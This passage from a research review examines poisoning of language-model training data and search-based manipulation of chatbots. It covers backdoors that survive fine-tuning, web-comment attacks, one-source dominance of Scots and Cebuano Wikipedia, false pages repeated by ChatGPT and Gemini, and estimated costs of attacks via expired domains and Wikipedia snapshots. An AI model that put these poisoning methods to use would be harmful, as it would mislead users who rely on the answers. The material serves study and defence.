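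In three of the four rows, the tenfold smaller share made a difference of less than two points. The bottom two rows are weak evidence because their shifts are close to the maximum. In the top two, dilution made almost no difference in one row and reduced the shift by nearly five points in the other. But within a single model, cutting the share from 0.01% to 0.001% reduced the shift from 9.5 points to 3.0 for the 65-million-parameter model and from 16.0 to 4.7 for the 150-million-parameter model. The amount of text therefore predicts the effect better than the share does, although the larger models' faster learning could be making up for the dilution, as it could in Souly and colleagues' main comparison.

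These amounts are far larger than 250 comments. At about 60 tokens each, 520,000 tokens is roughly 8,700 comments. With 4% of posted comments reaching the training corpus, an attacker would have to post about 220,000.

### How much of the preference outlasts fine-tuning

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's shift fell from 11.2 points to 2.3 at the lowest poisoning rate and from 19.0 to 2.6 at the highest, so a hundred times as much poison made almost no difference after fine-tuning. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining shifts in the large models vary without a pattern, and with only three pairs of brands, differences of a point or two may well be chance.

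The layout of the planted text also mattered. In the runs described so far, the speakers were labeled as a user and an assistant, and a filter could easily catch those labels. Without them, the largest pretrained model still shifted by 18.2 points at 0.1%, but after fine-tuning the shift was −0.3, indistinguishable from zero.

These results are hard to reconcile with two earlier ones. The preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted, for 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, lasted through post-training with no clear pattern by model size. The two studies used different planted texts, models and post-training, and neither tested which of these differences explains the disagreement.

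By contrast, the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted seldom worked straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent gives commands. Supervised fine-tuning taught the format. With an ordinary file path as the trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was then 92.0%, and it was 92.7% after two more stages of training. The backdoor worked better in larger models, and Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because such models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

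One possible explanation is that instruction data contains many ordinary questions with even-handed answers, which counteract a bias in favour of Citroen, but nothing about what to do when a particular file path appears. That would match the earlier finding that planted behaviour fades fastest when later training opposes it. The form of the poison may also matter. Hu and colleagues got their high success rate with planted documents that stated the backdoor's rule in plain prose, but the rate was only 3.2% with documents that imitated conversations. All of Graf and colleagues' comments were question-and-answer exchanges, so their results may not hold for other kinds of planted text.

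Their models were also tiny by current standards and went through only one stage of post-training. If retention keeps falling as models get larger, planted brand preferences would hardly matter in a commercial chatbot. But a trend across five small models is weak evidence, especially since Zhang and colleagues found no such trend in larger ones.

### What counts as the topic

Graf and colleagues did not count how many clean documents in the corpus mention the brands, so nobody can calculate the attacker's share of each topic. Boeing and Pfizer are among the most written-about companies in the world, so the planted text, at 0.001% of the corpus, was presumably a very small part of the text about them.

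The relevant topic may be narrower than that. Few pages discuss whether Citroen or Renault is better for rough roads, and fewer still answer in one sentence. This comparison could be something of a data void, even though there is plenty of text about each brand. Clean models also had little preference between the brands, which makes their answers easier to shift than they would be for the capital of France. Counting the clean pages that directly compare the two brands would help test whether the comparison is a data void.

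### Defences in the pipeline

Current filters mostly accept or reject a page as a whole. Graf and colleagues' first proposal is to have the extractor remove comments or pass them through stricter filters than the article. Tools such as Resiliparse already distinguish comment sections, so this might be easy to try. It would not help with forums, where the discussion is the main content. It would also discard honest comments, which may be some of the only clean documents available on an obscure subject. Removing them could leave less text on the topic and make it easier for an attacker to dominate by another route.

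The second proposal is to use provenance (where text comes from). Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or flag them for inspection. This spares pages that require registration, but it penalises a good article for having an open comment form.

A developer could also compare successive crawls of the same page and flag new comments. Most new comments are harmless, so the developer would need another sign of manipulation, such as similar claims appearing on many unrelated sites within a short time. The comparison would have to run before deduplication, because a pipeline like Olmo 3's keeps only the latest of several near-identical copies.

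Website owners can act earlier by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and using moderation tools that detect repetitive comments. WordPress runs many of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could block many planted comments at once. The researchers warn that attackers may find it easier to saturate the web in languages with less text, so these defences may matter most for developers of non-English models.

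## Small languages: when one author or bot writes much of the text

A low-resource language has little text on the web compared with English, so an attacker has less to compete with. Graf and colleagues warn that such a language may be easier to saturate with planted text, but they did not test this. Their pipeline kept only pages that a classifier rated as more than 65% likely to be English, and all their planted comments were in English.

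Single authors have written large parts of Wikipedia in several small languages, mostly with good intentions. Dominating a whole edition took them tens of thousands of articles or more, but a handful of documents could outnumber everything else in that edition on one topic. A model might still answer correctly from what it had learned in English.

Wikipedia matters more in languages with few speakers than in English. It is the largest source of online text for some of them, but it makes up only 0.067% of the documents (about one in 1,500) in Dolma 3, the collection used to train the English-language model Olmo 3.

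### Scots: an American teenager's articles

In August 2020 a Reddit user discovered that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had created nearly 23,000 articles in the Scots Wikipedia since 2013, or about nine a day. According to Verdict, the teenager seems to have acted in good faith, but translated individual words from English, sometimes incorrectly, and kept English grammar and sentence structure. *How a Scots Wikipedia scandal highlighted AI's data problem* (Rivero, 2020) describes the result as English "with a put-on Scottish accent".

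Reports differ on the teenager's share of the edition. Gizmodo Australia put it at roughly a third of about 60,000 articles. National Geographic's *Can TikTok resurrect Scots?* puts it at half, and Rivero says most. Dividing 23,000 by 60,000 gives 38%. The higher figures may include pages that other people started, because the teenager made over 100,000 edits and greatly expanded some existing articles.

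Some people doubted the edition long before the discovery. By 2014 an editor had proposed closing it, mistakenly believing it was a practical joke, but the teenager carried on until 2020.

### Cebuano: millions of articles from a few hundred sentences

Cebuano has between 16 and 20 million speakers, mostly in the Philippines, and its Wikipedia has the second-most articles, after the English one. Wilson (2020), in *The World’s Second Largest Wikipedia Is Written Almost Entirely by One Bot*, reports that a program called Lsjbot had created 5,331,028 of the Cebuano edition's 5,378,570 articles, or 99.12%. The edition has since grown to about 6.1 million articles.

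Sverker Johansson, the bot's Swedish creator, chose Cebuano because it is his wife's native language. He is not fluent in it, so she helped him write a few hundred sentence templates. For each article, the bot takes facts from a database such as GeoNames, which lists places around the world, and inserts them into the templates. An article about an animal might begin "The X is a Y that belongs to the Z family".

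Wilson's colleagues at Motherboard reviewed a random sample of 1,000 of the bot's articles and found most surprisingly well constructed. But Phiddian (2025), in *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot*, reports that volunteers found grammatical errors on many pages and sometimes factual ones. Any error in a template appears in every article where the bot used that template. If there were 300 templates and the average article contained five sentences, each template would appear about 89,000 times on average. Peng and colleagues' experiments on altered facts suggest that consistent errors like these affect a model more than scattered ones.

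The Cebuano edition had far too few people to check its pages. At the time of Wilson's article, it had six administrators, or one for about every 900,000 articles, compared with one for about every 5,000 in the English edition. In 2018 someone proposed deleting the whole edition, but the official Philippine Wikimedia community strongly opposed the proposal and it failed. Lsjbot has been largely inactive since 2021, partly because of the debate over its use.

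### Greenlandic: machine translation and a decision to close

Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers. In September 2025 the language committee of Wikimedia, the movement that runs Wikipedia, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. According to the committee's comment in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. People had filled pages with often nonsensical output from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and, more recently, AI tools such as Google Translate. The committee did not say how many articles were machine-made.

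Unlike in the other two cases, no single author dominated this edition. Several people using similar software could still have introduced similar errors, so counting authors may overstate how independent their articles are. The edition's only active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had been finding and deleting the bad text alone.

Unchecked machine translation is a more common problem than a single prolific writer. Volunteers in four African-language editions of Wikipedia have estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles are uncorrected machine translations. The errors can change the meaning completely. Wilson's example is "village pump", the name of a Wikipedia discussion page, which Google Translate could turn into Portuguese for "bomb the village".

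### Whether models learned from these pages

Developers commonly train language models on Wikipedia, so some models have probably been trained on some of this text. But neither Rivero nor Phiddian identifies a training corpus that contained the Scots or Cebuano articles. Rivero says that models could have based their whole understanding of Scots on the teenager's pages. The Greenlandic decision concerns the risk that the articles would misrepresent the language and doesn't mention training. The three cases show that one source can dominate a public collection of text, but not how much a model learns from that source.

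Deleting the pages would not remove them from text that developers had already collected. After the scandal, volunteers deleted many of the teenager's articles, and the Scots edition has shrunk to about 34,000 articles. A dataset that combines crawls from many years could still contain the old versions. Olmo 3's developers kept the latest copy from each group of near-identical pages, but a deleted page has no later copy to replace it. A thoroughly rewritten page may differ so much from the original that a similar pipeline would keep both. Greenlandic text may also stay online, because the committee wanted any remaining content moved to the Incubator, Wikimedia's site for trial editions.

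David Yarowsky, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University whom Rivero interviewed, warns that training a translation system on another system's output reinforces existing errors. If a translation program fills a Wikipedia edition and the program's next version trains on that edition, the errors can persist without anyone planting them.

Testing may not reveal that a model has learned faulty Scots. Jeanna Matthews of Clarkson University told Rivero that developers often test models on Wikipedia text. If a test were made from the teenager's articles, a model that had learned the teenager's version of Scots could outscore one that wrote better Scots.

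### Dominating a language or a single topic

The topic-share formula also works for a Wikipedia edition or a whole language if we count every document in it as being on the topic. Scots Wikipedia, at 60,000 articles, would have about 37,000 without the teenager's 23,000. An author would have to add 37,000 articles to those to make up half of the edition, and 333,000 to make up 90%.

If a Scottish village has one article in the Scots edition and appears on four other Scots pages, five new documents about the village would make up half of the Scots documents that mention it.

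| What the author wants to dominate | Documents by other people or bots | Documents needed for 50% | Documents needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cebuano Wikipedia in early 2020 | 5.38 million | 5.38 million | 48.4 million |
| Scots Wikipedia without the teenager's articles | 37,000 | 37,000 | 333,000 |
| A village with five documents in Scots (hypothetical) | 5 | 5 | 45 |

The first two rows cover only Wikipedia. If a corpus also contained 100,000 Scots documents from the rest of the web, the teenager's share would fall from 38% to 14%. Reducing the bot's share of Cebuano to 50% would take far more text, about 5.3 million Cebuano documents from outside Wikipedia.

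A large Wikipedia edition can still lack articles on the subjects that matter most to its readers. Lsjbot wrote about 4 million articles on geography and a couple of million on plants and animals. Before that, another bot had added thousands of articles to the Cebuano edition on French communes, the country's smallest units of local government, while articles on subjects relevant to Cebuano speakers were sparse. If nobody has written in Cebuano about a local election candidate, the first page to do so has a topic share of 100%, and the millions of articles on other subjects don't reduce it.

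But five poisoned documents may be too few for a model to learn from, since even 100 were not enough to create Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. The clean documents may also be too few, so the model's answer could depend mostly on what it learned in other languages.

### What English text can correct

A model that has learned in English that Paris is the capital of France, and can also read and write Cebuano, may be able to give the same answer in Cebuano. If it can, a million English documents on the subject protect the Cebuano answer as well. We can extend the topic-share formula to include this effect. Let k be the number of planted documents in the small language, m the number of clean ones in that language, and e the number of clean ones in English. Let t be the influence of an English document on an answer in the small language, relative to one written in that language. Then

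s = k / (k + m + t·e)

The formula treats influence as additive, which is a great simplification. The value of t is unknown and probably depends on the model, the language and the fact. Even so, the formula shows which topics English text could protect. The table gives an attacker's effective share when there are 45 planted documents and five clean ones in the same language.

| Subject | t = 0 | t = 0.0001 | t = 0.01 | t = 1 |
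|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, with a million English documents | 90% | 30% | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| Local, with 20 English documents | 90% | 90% | 90% | 64% |

Very little transfer would be enough to protect the famous subject, but even complete transfer would leave the attacker mostly in control of the local one. If t is above zero, data voids in small languages are mainly a danger for subjects that English speakers also ignore, such as villages, local officials and regional products. For many of these subjects, an attacker could instead plant text in English and rely on transfer to affect answers in the small language.

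Experiments within a single language give some reason to doubt that transfer between languages is complete. Tian and Rizoiu's models learned to complete English sentences with a false capital, but often failed to apply it to other English questions about the same country. If a planted claim doesn't carry over to a rephrased question, it may not carry over to another language either. Correct facts learned in English could also fail to carry over, which would weaken the protection they provide.

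An invented trigger phrase might transfer more easily, because someone can type the same string into a prompt in any language. Souly and colleagues' switch from English to German doesn't test this, because they didn't plant a behaviour in one language and look for it in another. To test transfer, researchers would plant a claim or trigger in Cebuano, ask about it in Cebuano and English, and vary the number of clean documents in each language.

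English text might correct a false fact that a model learned from another language, but it can't correct the model's grammar and vocabulary in that language. The Scots case did most of its damage to grammar and vocabulary. If a model trained on the teenager's articles and on English, the same English sentence structure would have appeared in both, and genuine Scots text would have been the only evidence against it. In the Cebuano case, too, the language was a bigger problem than the content. Josh Lim, who edits other Philippine-language Wikipedias, told Phiddian that the facts in Lsjbot's articles were true whatever one thought of the translations. The best-documented cases of one source dominating a language are therefore mainly about how the language is written, and are weak evidence about whether an attacker could plant false claims in it.

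The consequences also depend on whether speakers have an alternative. Rivero points out that Cebuano speakers, unlike Scots speakers, are unlikely to have AI tools in another language they speak equally well. But Phiddian reports that people in the Philippines view English Wikipedia more than 100 million times a month and the Cebuano edition only tens of thousands of times. These figures include people who don't speak Cebuano, so they don't show which language a Cebuano speaker would use with a chatbot. Still, they suggest that few people read the Cebuano pages closely enough to report mistakes.

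### Filters that have to recognise the language

An English-only filter should remove nearly all text in Greenlandic or Cebuano, planted or not. Scots is harder to filter out because it is so close to English. The teenager's articles used English grammar and many English words, so they may have been more likely than genuine Scots to pass the filter, though they would hardly matter in a large English corpus.

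A similar mistake could be serious in a Scots corpus. Developers need labelled examples to train a program that identifies Scots, and Wikipedia is an obvious source. If most of the examples were the teenager's, the program could accept pseudo-Scots more often than real Scots. Suppose it accepted 80% of the teenager's 23,000 articles and 40% of the other 37,000. The teenager's share would rise from 38% to 55%. If the two rates were reversed, it would fall to 24%.

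Quality filters can have the same weakness. Graf and colleagues note that developers often train these classifiers on signals such as how much a page resembles Wikipedia. This is sensible for English, but in a language whose Wikipedia is mostly bad machine translation, such a classifier could keep the worst text available and discard a well-written local news page that looks nothing like an encyclopedia article.

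Graf and colleagues' measurements also suggest how an attack through web comments might differ in another language. Of the pages with comments that survived text extraction, 28.8% passed the general rules on matters such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed as English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier. An attacker who chose only pages in the language the developer was collecting could avoid most losses at the language step. If the classifier recognised every such page and the other rates stayed the same, a posted comment's chance of inclusion would be

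0.719 × 0.288 × 0.471 ≈ 0.098

or about 10%, compared with 4% for pages in any language. This applies to English as much as to Cebuano, and the other rates could be very different in a language for which the filters work badly.

A small language also has fewer pages where an attacker can comment. If a crawl contains 10,000 pages in the language and 3.4% of them have comments, the share in Graf and colleagues' sample, an attacker could comment on 340 pages. One comment on each would put only about 33 planted documents in the corpus, enough to dominate many individual topics but not the language. The teenager and Lsjbot avoided this limit by creating new pages.

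### Repeating or limiting small-language data

Developers who want a model to work in many languages may repeat the text from small ones so that English doesn't overwhelm it. Suppose a developer draws from each language in proportion to n^α, where n is the amount of text available and α is a number between 0 and 1. The number of times the model goes through a language's text is then proportional to

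n^α / n = n^(α − 1)

If α is 0.5 and a language has a ten-thousandth as much text as English, the model trains on that text 100 times as often as on the English text. Ten planted documents would then appear as many times as 1,000 unrepeated ones. The clean documents on the topic would be repeated just as often, so the planted documents' share would stay the same, but the repetition might bring them past the minimum number of appearances a model needs to learn anything from them.

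It is unclear whether repeated documents affect a model as much as the same number of different ones. Twenty-five documents repeated ten times give a model as many examples as 250 different documents, but with less variety. Alber and colleagues' more heavily poisoned medical models must have trained on each false article several times, but the researchers did not compare repeated articles with an equal number of new ones. Deduplication before training doesn't prevent this repetition, because the developer repeats the text afterwards.

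Limiting how much text is taken from a language leaves fewer articles by other authors but doesn't necessarily reduce a bot's share. If a developer took a random 100,000 articles from the Cebuano Wikipedia of early 2020, about 99,100 would be Lsjbot's, the same 99% share as in the full edition, and fewer than 900 would come from anyone else, including other bots. Deduplication might help more, since many of Lsjbot's articles differ by only a few words. But if it removed nine out of ten of the bot's articles and nothing else, the bot would still account for 92% of the edition.

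A developer could instead limit the number of articles from each author. Wikipedia makes this easier than most websites because it records who created every page, which is how one of its administrators counted Lsjbot's articles. An attacker could get around such a limit by using many accounts, but the teenager on Scots Wikipedia and Lsjbot on Cebuano Wikipedia would both have been easy to find.

Writing more clean text would help both the language and individual topics. Yarowsky advises speakers to publish a lot in their language, whether as news, stories, Wikipedia articles or forum discussions. Within days of the Scots discovery, 74 people had joined a Facebook group for editors. To match the teenager's output, each would have had to write roughly 310 articles. But five people writing one page each could double the clean text on the hypothetical village.

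## Invented claims with a single source: training compared with live search

The teenager on Scots Wikipedia and the Cebuano bot each wrote thousands of articles. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, wrote one false page ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they can eat. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating it.

The chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching the web as they answered, although some commentators called this poisoned training data. A false claim found through search can come from a single page and disappear within days, whereas one learned in training probably needs many documents and months to appear but can last as long as the model is in use.

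### One page about hot dogs

Germain describes the test in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a Scientific American podcast interview. Lily Ray, a search-optimisation consultant, had told him that people were manipulating chatbots just by publishing articles on their own websites. He tried it on his personal site, which gets little traffic. He wrote that competitive hot-dog eating was popular among technology journalists and ranked himself first in a South Dakota contest that never took place. He listed invented reporters below himself, along with real ones who had agreed to be included. The article took him 20 minutes, according to his BBC report, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026).

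Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data on searches for the subject was a flat line. Germain had found an almost perfect data void, and his page was probably the only one on the topic.

Less than 24 hours later, the false ranking appeared in Google's Gemini app, in ChatGPT and in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. Infobae's *Engañan a Gemini y ChatGPT para que den información falsa* (2026) also lists AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, did not repeat the claim. Infobae reports that Claude recognised it as a possible joke, while Gizmodo says Claude may just have been slower to pick up the page.

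Some of the other chatbots' answers also mentioned that the ranking might be a joke. Germain then added "this is not satire" to the page, and for a while the answers treated the claim more seriously.

Google and OpenAI both acknowledged to the BBC that their tools can make mistakes. Google said its filters keep 99% of results free of spam, and OpenAI said it works to detect and stop manipulation. Google's figure could be right even if its filters fail on most data voids, because people rarely search for those subjects.

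### Why one day is too soon for training

In retrieval, the chatbot sends a query to a search engine and adds text from the resulting pages to the model's prompt before the model answers. The model's parameters don't change, so it doesn't need repeated examples. One page can be enough for the model to repeat an invented claim if the search engine returns that page and nothing else contradicts it.

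Training takes much longer. A single crawl can take two weeks, and filtering the text, training a model and testing it before release usually take months. A company could fine-tune an existing chatbot on new pages more quickly, but one page would probably have little effect.

Other details point to retrieval. The chatbots cited Germain's page as their source, and Gemini's answer copied it almost word for word. The answers also seemed to change after he edited the page. An anonymous reader of Schneier's blog posted an answer from xAI's chatbot Grok that listed Schneier's post, published less than four hours earlier, among the coverage of the stunt. If the comment is genuine, live search is the only plausible explanation for Grok's answer.

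Schneier's title nevertheless describes the case as poisoned training data, and Gizmodo suggests that companies are feeding new pages into their models without vetting them. Landymore's explanation in *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* is more likely: the trick exploits live searches for answers missing from the training data.

The two routes differ in ways that matter to both attackers and defenders:

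| | Live search | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the claim appears | Hours or days | Usually months, until the developer releases a model trained on newer text |
| Pages needed | One, if the search engine returns it | Unknown for a simple claim; the gibberish backdoor failed with 100 and worked with 250 |
| What happens after the page is removed | The claim usually fades once the search index updates | The claim can stay in the model, and saved crawls keep copies of the page |
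| Who can correct the answer | The page's author, the search company, or anyone whose correction the search engine returns | The developer; other people's corrections reach only models trained later |

A removed page can remain briefly in Google's AI answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Index Serving Delayed Compared To Web Results* describes a page that was missing from ordinary results but still linked in an AI Overview until later the same day. Sites that Google had removed from its index as a penalty sometimes stayed in AI answers for a few days. Search Engine Roundtable later reported that Glenn Gabe, who tracks such penalties, had run tests and thought Google had eliminated the delay.

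### What repeat tests found

When Gizmodo asked Google which technology journalists can eat the most hot dogs, the AI Overview no longer named Germain and said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first said that no data was available and gave a hypothetical ranking. When Gizmodo asked for real information, ChatGPT named Germain, called the story misleading or humorous, and linked to his page and several follow-ups.

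Gizmodo took this as a sign that the companies had updated their systems. A simpler possibility for ChatGPT is that the first answer came from training alone and the request for real information prompted a search. By then, a search would have returned reports about the hoax as well as the original page. Gizmodo does not say whether ChatGPT searched the web either time.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title from Germain with an article that put her first in a later contest, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. He told Scientific American that the main reason was probably the extra attention his claim had received. The BBC had repeated it while explaining that it was false, and several blogs had written about it too. Notopoulos therefore had to compete with other pages on the subject, while Germain had started with no competition. Even the BBC article may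 have helped his page against hers.

Germain had also published a page about traffic police who were supposedly famous for hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for them during the podcast, after Germain's BBC report had appeared, Google's AI Overview described two of his invented officers as real. Whatever changed the hot-dog answers had not fixed the general weakness by then.

### Commercial uses and Google's spam policy

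Companies use the same method to promote products. Germain found that one brand of cannabis gummies had gotten an AI tool to describe its products as "free from side effects". Harpreet Chatha, another search consultant, showed him Google's AI results for the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey, which came from press releases that companies had paid to distribute. Many people write about hair transplants, but few independent writers compare Turkish clinics, so the narrower question may still be close to a data void.

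A private person's name can also be a data void. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* that the FBI alleges an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to pass as a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Retrieval is again a more likely route than training because AI Overviews draw on search results, but the allegation doesn't establish how the false claim got into the overviews.

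On 15 May 2026 Google changed the opening sentence of its spam policies. The old version defined spam as deceiving users or manipulating Search into ranking content highly, and the new one adds attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in Search (Schwartz, *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*). Ticong (2026), in *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, connects the change with the BBC's investigation, but Google says it only clarified rules it was already enforcing. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) also found no new rules. Google had said earlier, in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, that its main anti-spam protections covered AI Overviews. If so, Germain's page got past existing protections.

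Under the policy, Google may rank an offending site lower or leave it out of search results. Many of the practices the policy lists involve large numbers of pages, paid links or hidden text, so automated systems may have more trouble recognising a single ordinary-looking page with a false claim. The penalties apply only to Google Search, so they don't remove a page from a training corpus or prevent another company's chatbot from finding it.

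### How to tell the two routes apart

To separate the routes, ask the same model the same question with search switched on and with it switched off. Then compare the page's publication date with the model's training cut-off, the date of the newest text in its training data. If the claim appears with search on, the possible results are:

| Result with search off | Page published after the cut-off | Page published before the cut-off |
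|---|---|---|
| Claim absent | Live search | Probably live search |
| Claim appears | A wrong cut-off date, a hidden search, or a hint in the question | Probably training, unless the model guessed |

One answer with search off isn't enough, because a model may recall a weakly learned claim only occasionally. If it repeats the claim in a fraction q of its answers, the chance that n independent answers all omit it is

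(1 − q)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing the claim at least once, the tester needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

This means asking 29 times for a claim that appears in 10% of answers, and 299 times for one that appears in 1%. Each attempt should be a new conversation, since a model can copy the claim from an earlier answer.

The question should not contain the claim either. A model asked about "the hot-dog champion Thomas Germain" might agree that he is one without ever having processed his page. A tester can check for this by asking about a similar claim that nobody has published. If the model accepts that claim too, its answers about the planted one are poor evidence that it was trained on the page.

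AI Overviews are harder to test because they are part of a search engine and users can't run them without search. A tester would have to question the underlying model through a service that lets users switch search off. The cut-off date can also mislead, because developers may include newer text in post-training.

Gizmodo, Landymore and Ticong describe no test of the hot-dog claim with search off. The only evidence for retrieval is therefore the timing, the citations and the number of pages, but together these are strong. A model whose training text ended before February 2026 cannot have learned the claim from Germain's page.

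Models with later cut-offs may have trained on it and on the articles that exposed it. If those articles outnumber pages that present the ranking as true, such models would be more likely to associate Germain with a hoax than with a championship.

### Bixonimania, an invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that haven't been peer reviewed) about it. They gave the preprints' lead author a name that translates as "lying loser", and stated outright in at least one of the papers that it was made up.

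By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a relatively rare condition, Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might fit it. Osmanovic Thunström had designed the project partly to show how training data shapes a model's answers, and she was surprised by how much weight the systems gave preprints.

Retrieval is still the better explanation for the answers in April. At most four months had passed, which would have been very quick for a new model, and the team had published only four documents. Copilot was also part of the Bing search engine. But the timing is weaker evidence than in the hot-dog test, because a few months don't rule out training as firmly as one day does. Smithsonian magazine doesn't report any comparison with search switched off.

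The wording of the questions also matters. Some answers came from asking about bixonimania by name, and a model might invent a plausible description of any disease a user mentions. Others came from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. If an answer included the name when the user had not supplied it, the system must have got it from a search or its training data.

Training is a more plausible source for later answers. Smithsonian magazine suggests that ChatGPT might still have pointed users to bixonimania in 2025, by which time developers could have trained models on text from early 2024. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that the claim had also spread beyond its original source, because three researchers in India cited the preprints as genuine in a paper in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted it. The preprint server has taken down both preprints,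 but a developer removing bixonimania from a training corpus would also have to find any saved copies and the papers that cite the preprints.

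## What an attack costs when counted by corpus, by document and by topic

A single page was enough to fool chatbots that search the web, but an attack on training has to get many documents into a corpus. Researchers first estimated the cost by the share of the corpus affected. They found that $60 could buy 0.01% of an image collection, and argued that 0.1% of a text corpus was within an attacker's reach. Neither figure shows how much text it takes to mislead a model about one subject.

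When counted by topic, the number of attempts an attack needs varies widely between subjects. If an attacker used the web comments that Graf and colleagues studied, a 90% share would take about 277,000 attempts for a topic with 40 clean documents and about 7 billion for one with a million. An invented phrase would take about 190,000 attempts.

### Sixty dollars for 0.01% of an image collection

Most early poisoning studies assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker would get that access.

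The first method exploited the way developers share image collections. A collection such as LAION-400M contains captions and web addresses rather than pictures, so each user has to download the pictures again. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses.

At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures. The buyer could not change the captions, and the new pictures would reach only people who downloaded the collection after the purchase. But when Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains and returned an error to every request, they counted over 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

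Even in this early work, the subject of the poisoned data mattered more than its share of the collection. An attacker with a specific aim needed far fewer pictures, but they had to have suitable captions. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the collection, and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They had picked pictures whose captions named the wrong answer they wanted. The domains hosting those pictures would have cost up to $1,000 in total, or up to a dollar per picture, compared with about 0.15 cents for pictures on any subject.

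This attack has since become harder. Six collections, including LAION-400M, now come with a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file does. The most popular download program can check these codes and reject altered files. But the check also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million pictures in an older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original codes.

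Developers of text corpora usually work from saved copies, so a later owner of a domain can't change the text the developers have already collected. The new owner could publish new pages, but these would reach a corpus only if a crawler collected them and the filters kept them.

### From 6.5% of Wikipedia to 0.27% of a corpus

The second method in Carlini and colleagues' paper targets Wikipedia, whose operators publish complete copies on a regular schedule for developers to download. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but a false edit stays in the published copy if the copying program reaches the article before an editor does. The program works through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before it is copied.

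The researchers estimated from 18 months of editing records that at least 6.5% of such edits to English Wikipedia would end up in the copy. They made no edits themselves. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because smaller editions have more predictable copying times. Estimates across languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

To defend their 0.1% poisoning rate, Zhang and colleagues multiplied this 6.5% by Wikipedia's share of an early Olmo corpus, which gave 0.27% of the corpus.

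However, an attacker would have to edit every article once to reach the 6.5% success rate. English Wikipedia has roughly 7 million articles and the copying takes nearly a day, so this would require about 80 edits a second. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that limits on editing speed and bans on IP addresses would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. They also suggest that Wikipedia hold each copy for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. By their figures, editors would catch 90% of vandalism within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes.

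The figure Zhang and colleagues get by multiplying also depends on how much other text the developer collects. The table applies the same 6.5% to four corpora. BERT is an early language model from Google, and Dolma 3 is the text collection used to train Olmo 3.

| Corpus | Wikipedia's share | Share an attacker could poison at 6.5% |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's training text | over 75% of words | 4.9% |
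| The Pile | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Early Olmo corpus | 4.3% | 0.28% |
| Dolma 3 | 0.067% of documents | 0.004% |

As a share of the corpus, the attack looks about a thousand times weaker against Dolma 3 than against BERT, although the attacker would have altered a similar number of articles. The comparison is rough because some shares are measured in words and others in documents. If one of those articles is about a village that only four other documents mention, adding billions of pages on other subjects does little to correct it.

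### A cost model by topic

An attacker needs enough documents for the language model to learn the planted claim, and enough to reach the desired share of the topic. The simple model below illustrates how these two requirements combine. It joins results from separate experiments, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

Let L be the learning threshold, the smallest number of documents from which the model learns the claim. As before, m is the number of clean documents on the topic, s the target topic share and p the inclusion probability. If c is the price of one attempt, then

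documents needed: k = the larger of L and s·m / (1 − s)

attempts: k / p

cost: c·k / p

The table uses a threshold of 250, a target share of 90% and an inclusion probability of 0.13%. The price of one cent per attempt is hypothetical.

| Topic | Clean documents | Documents needed | Attempts | Cost at 1 cent per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented phrase | 0 | 250 | 190,000 | $1,900 |
| Obscure subject | 40 | 360 | 277,000 | $2,800 |
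| Well-covered subject | 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 7 billion | $70 million |

The text is cheap. Alber and colleagues' false medical articles cost about a quarter of a cent each, and most attempts end before the attacker needs any text. Accounts, internet addresses and getting past moderators would probably cost more, but the studies behind this model did not estimate those costs.

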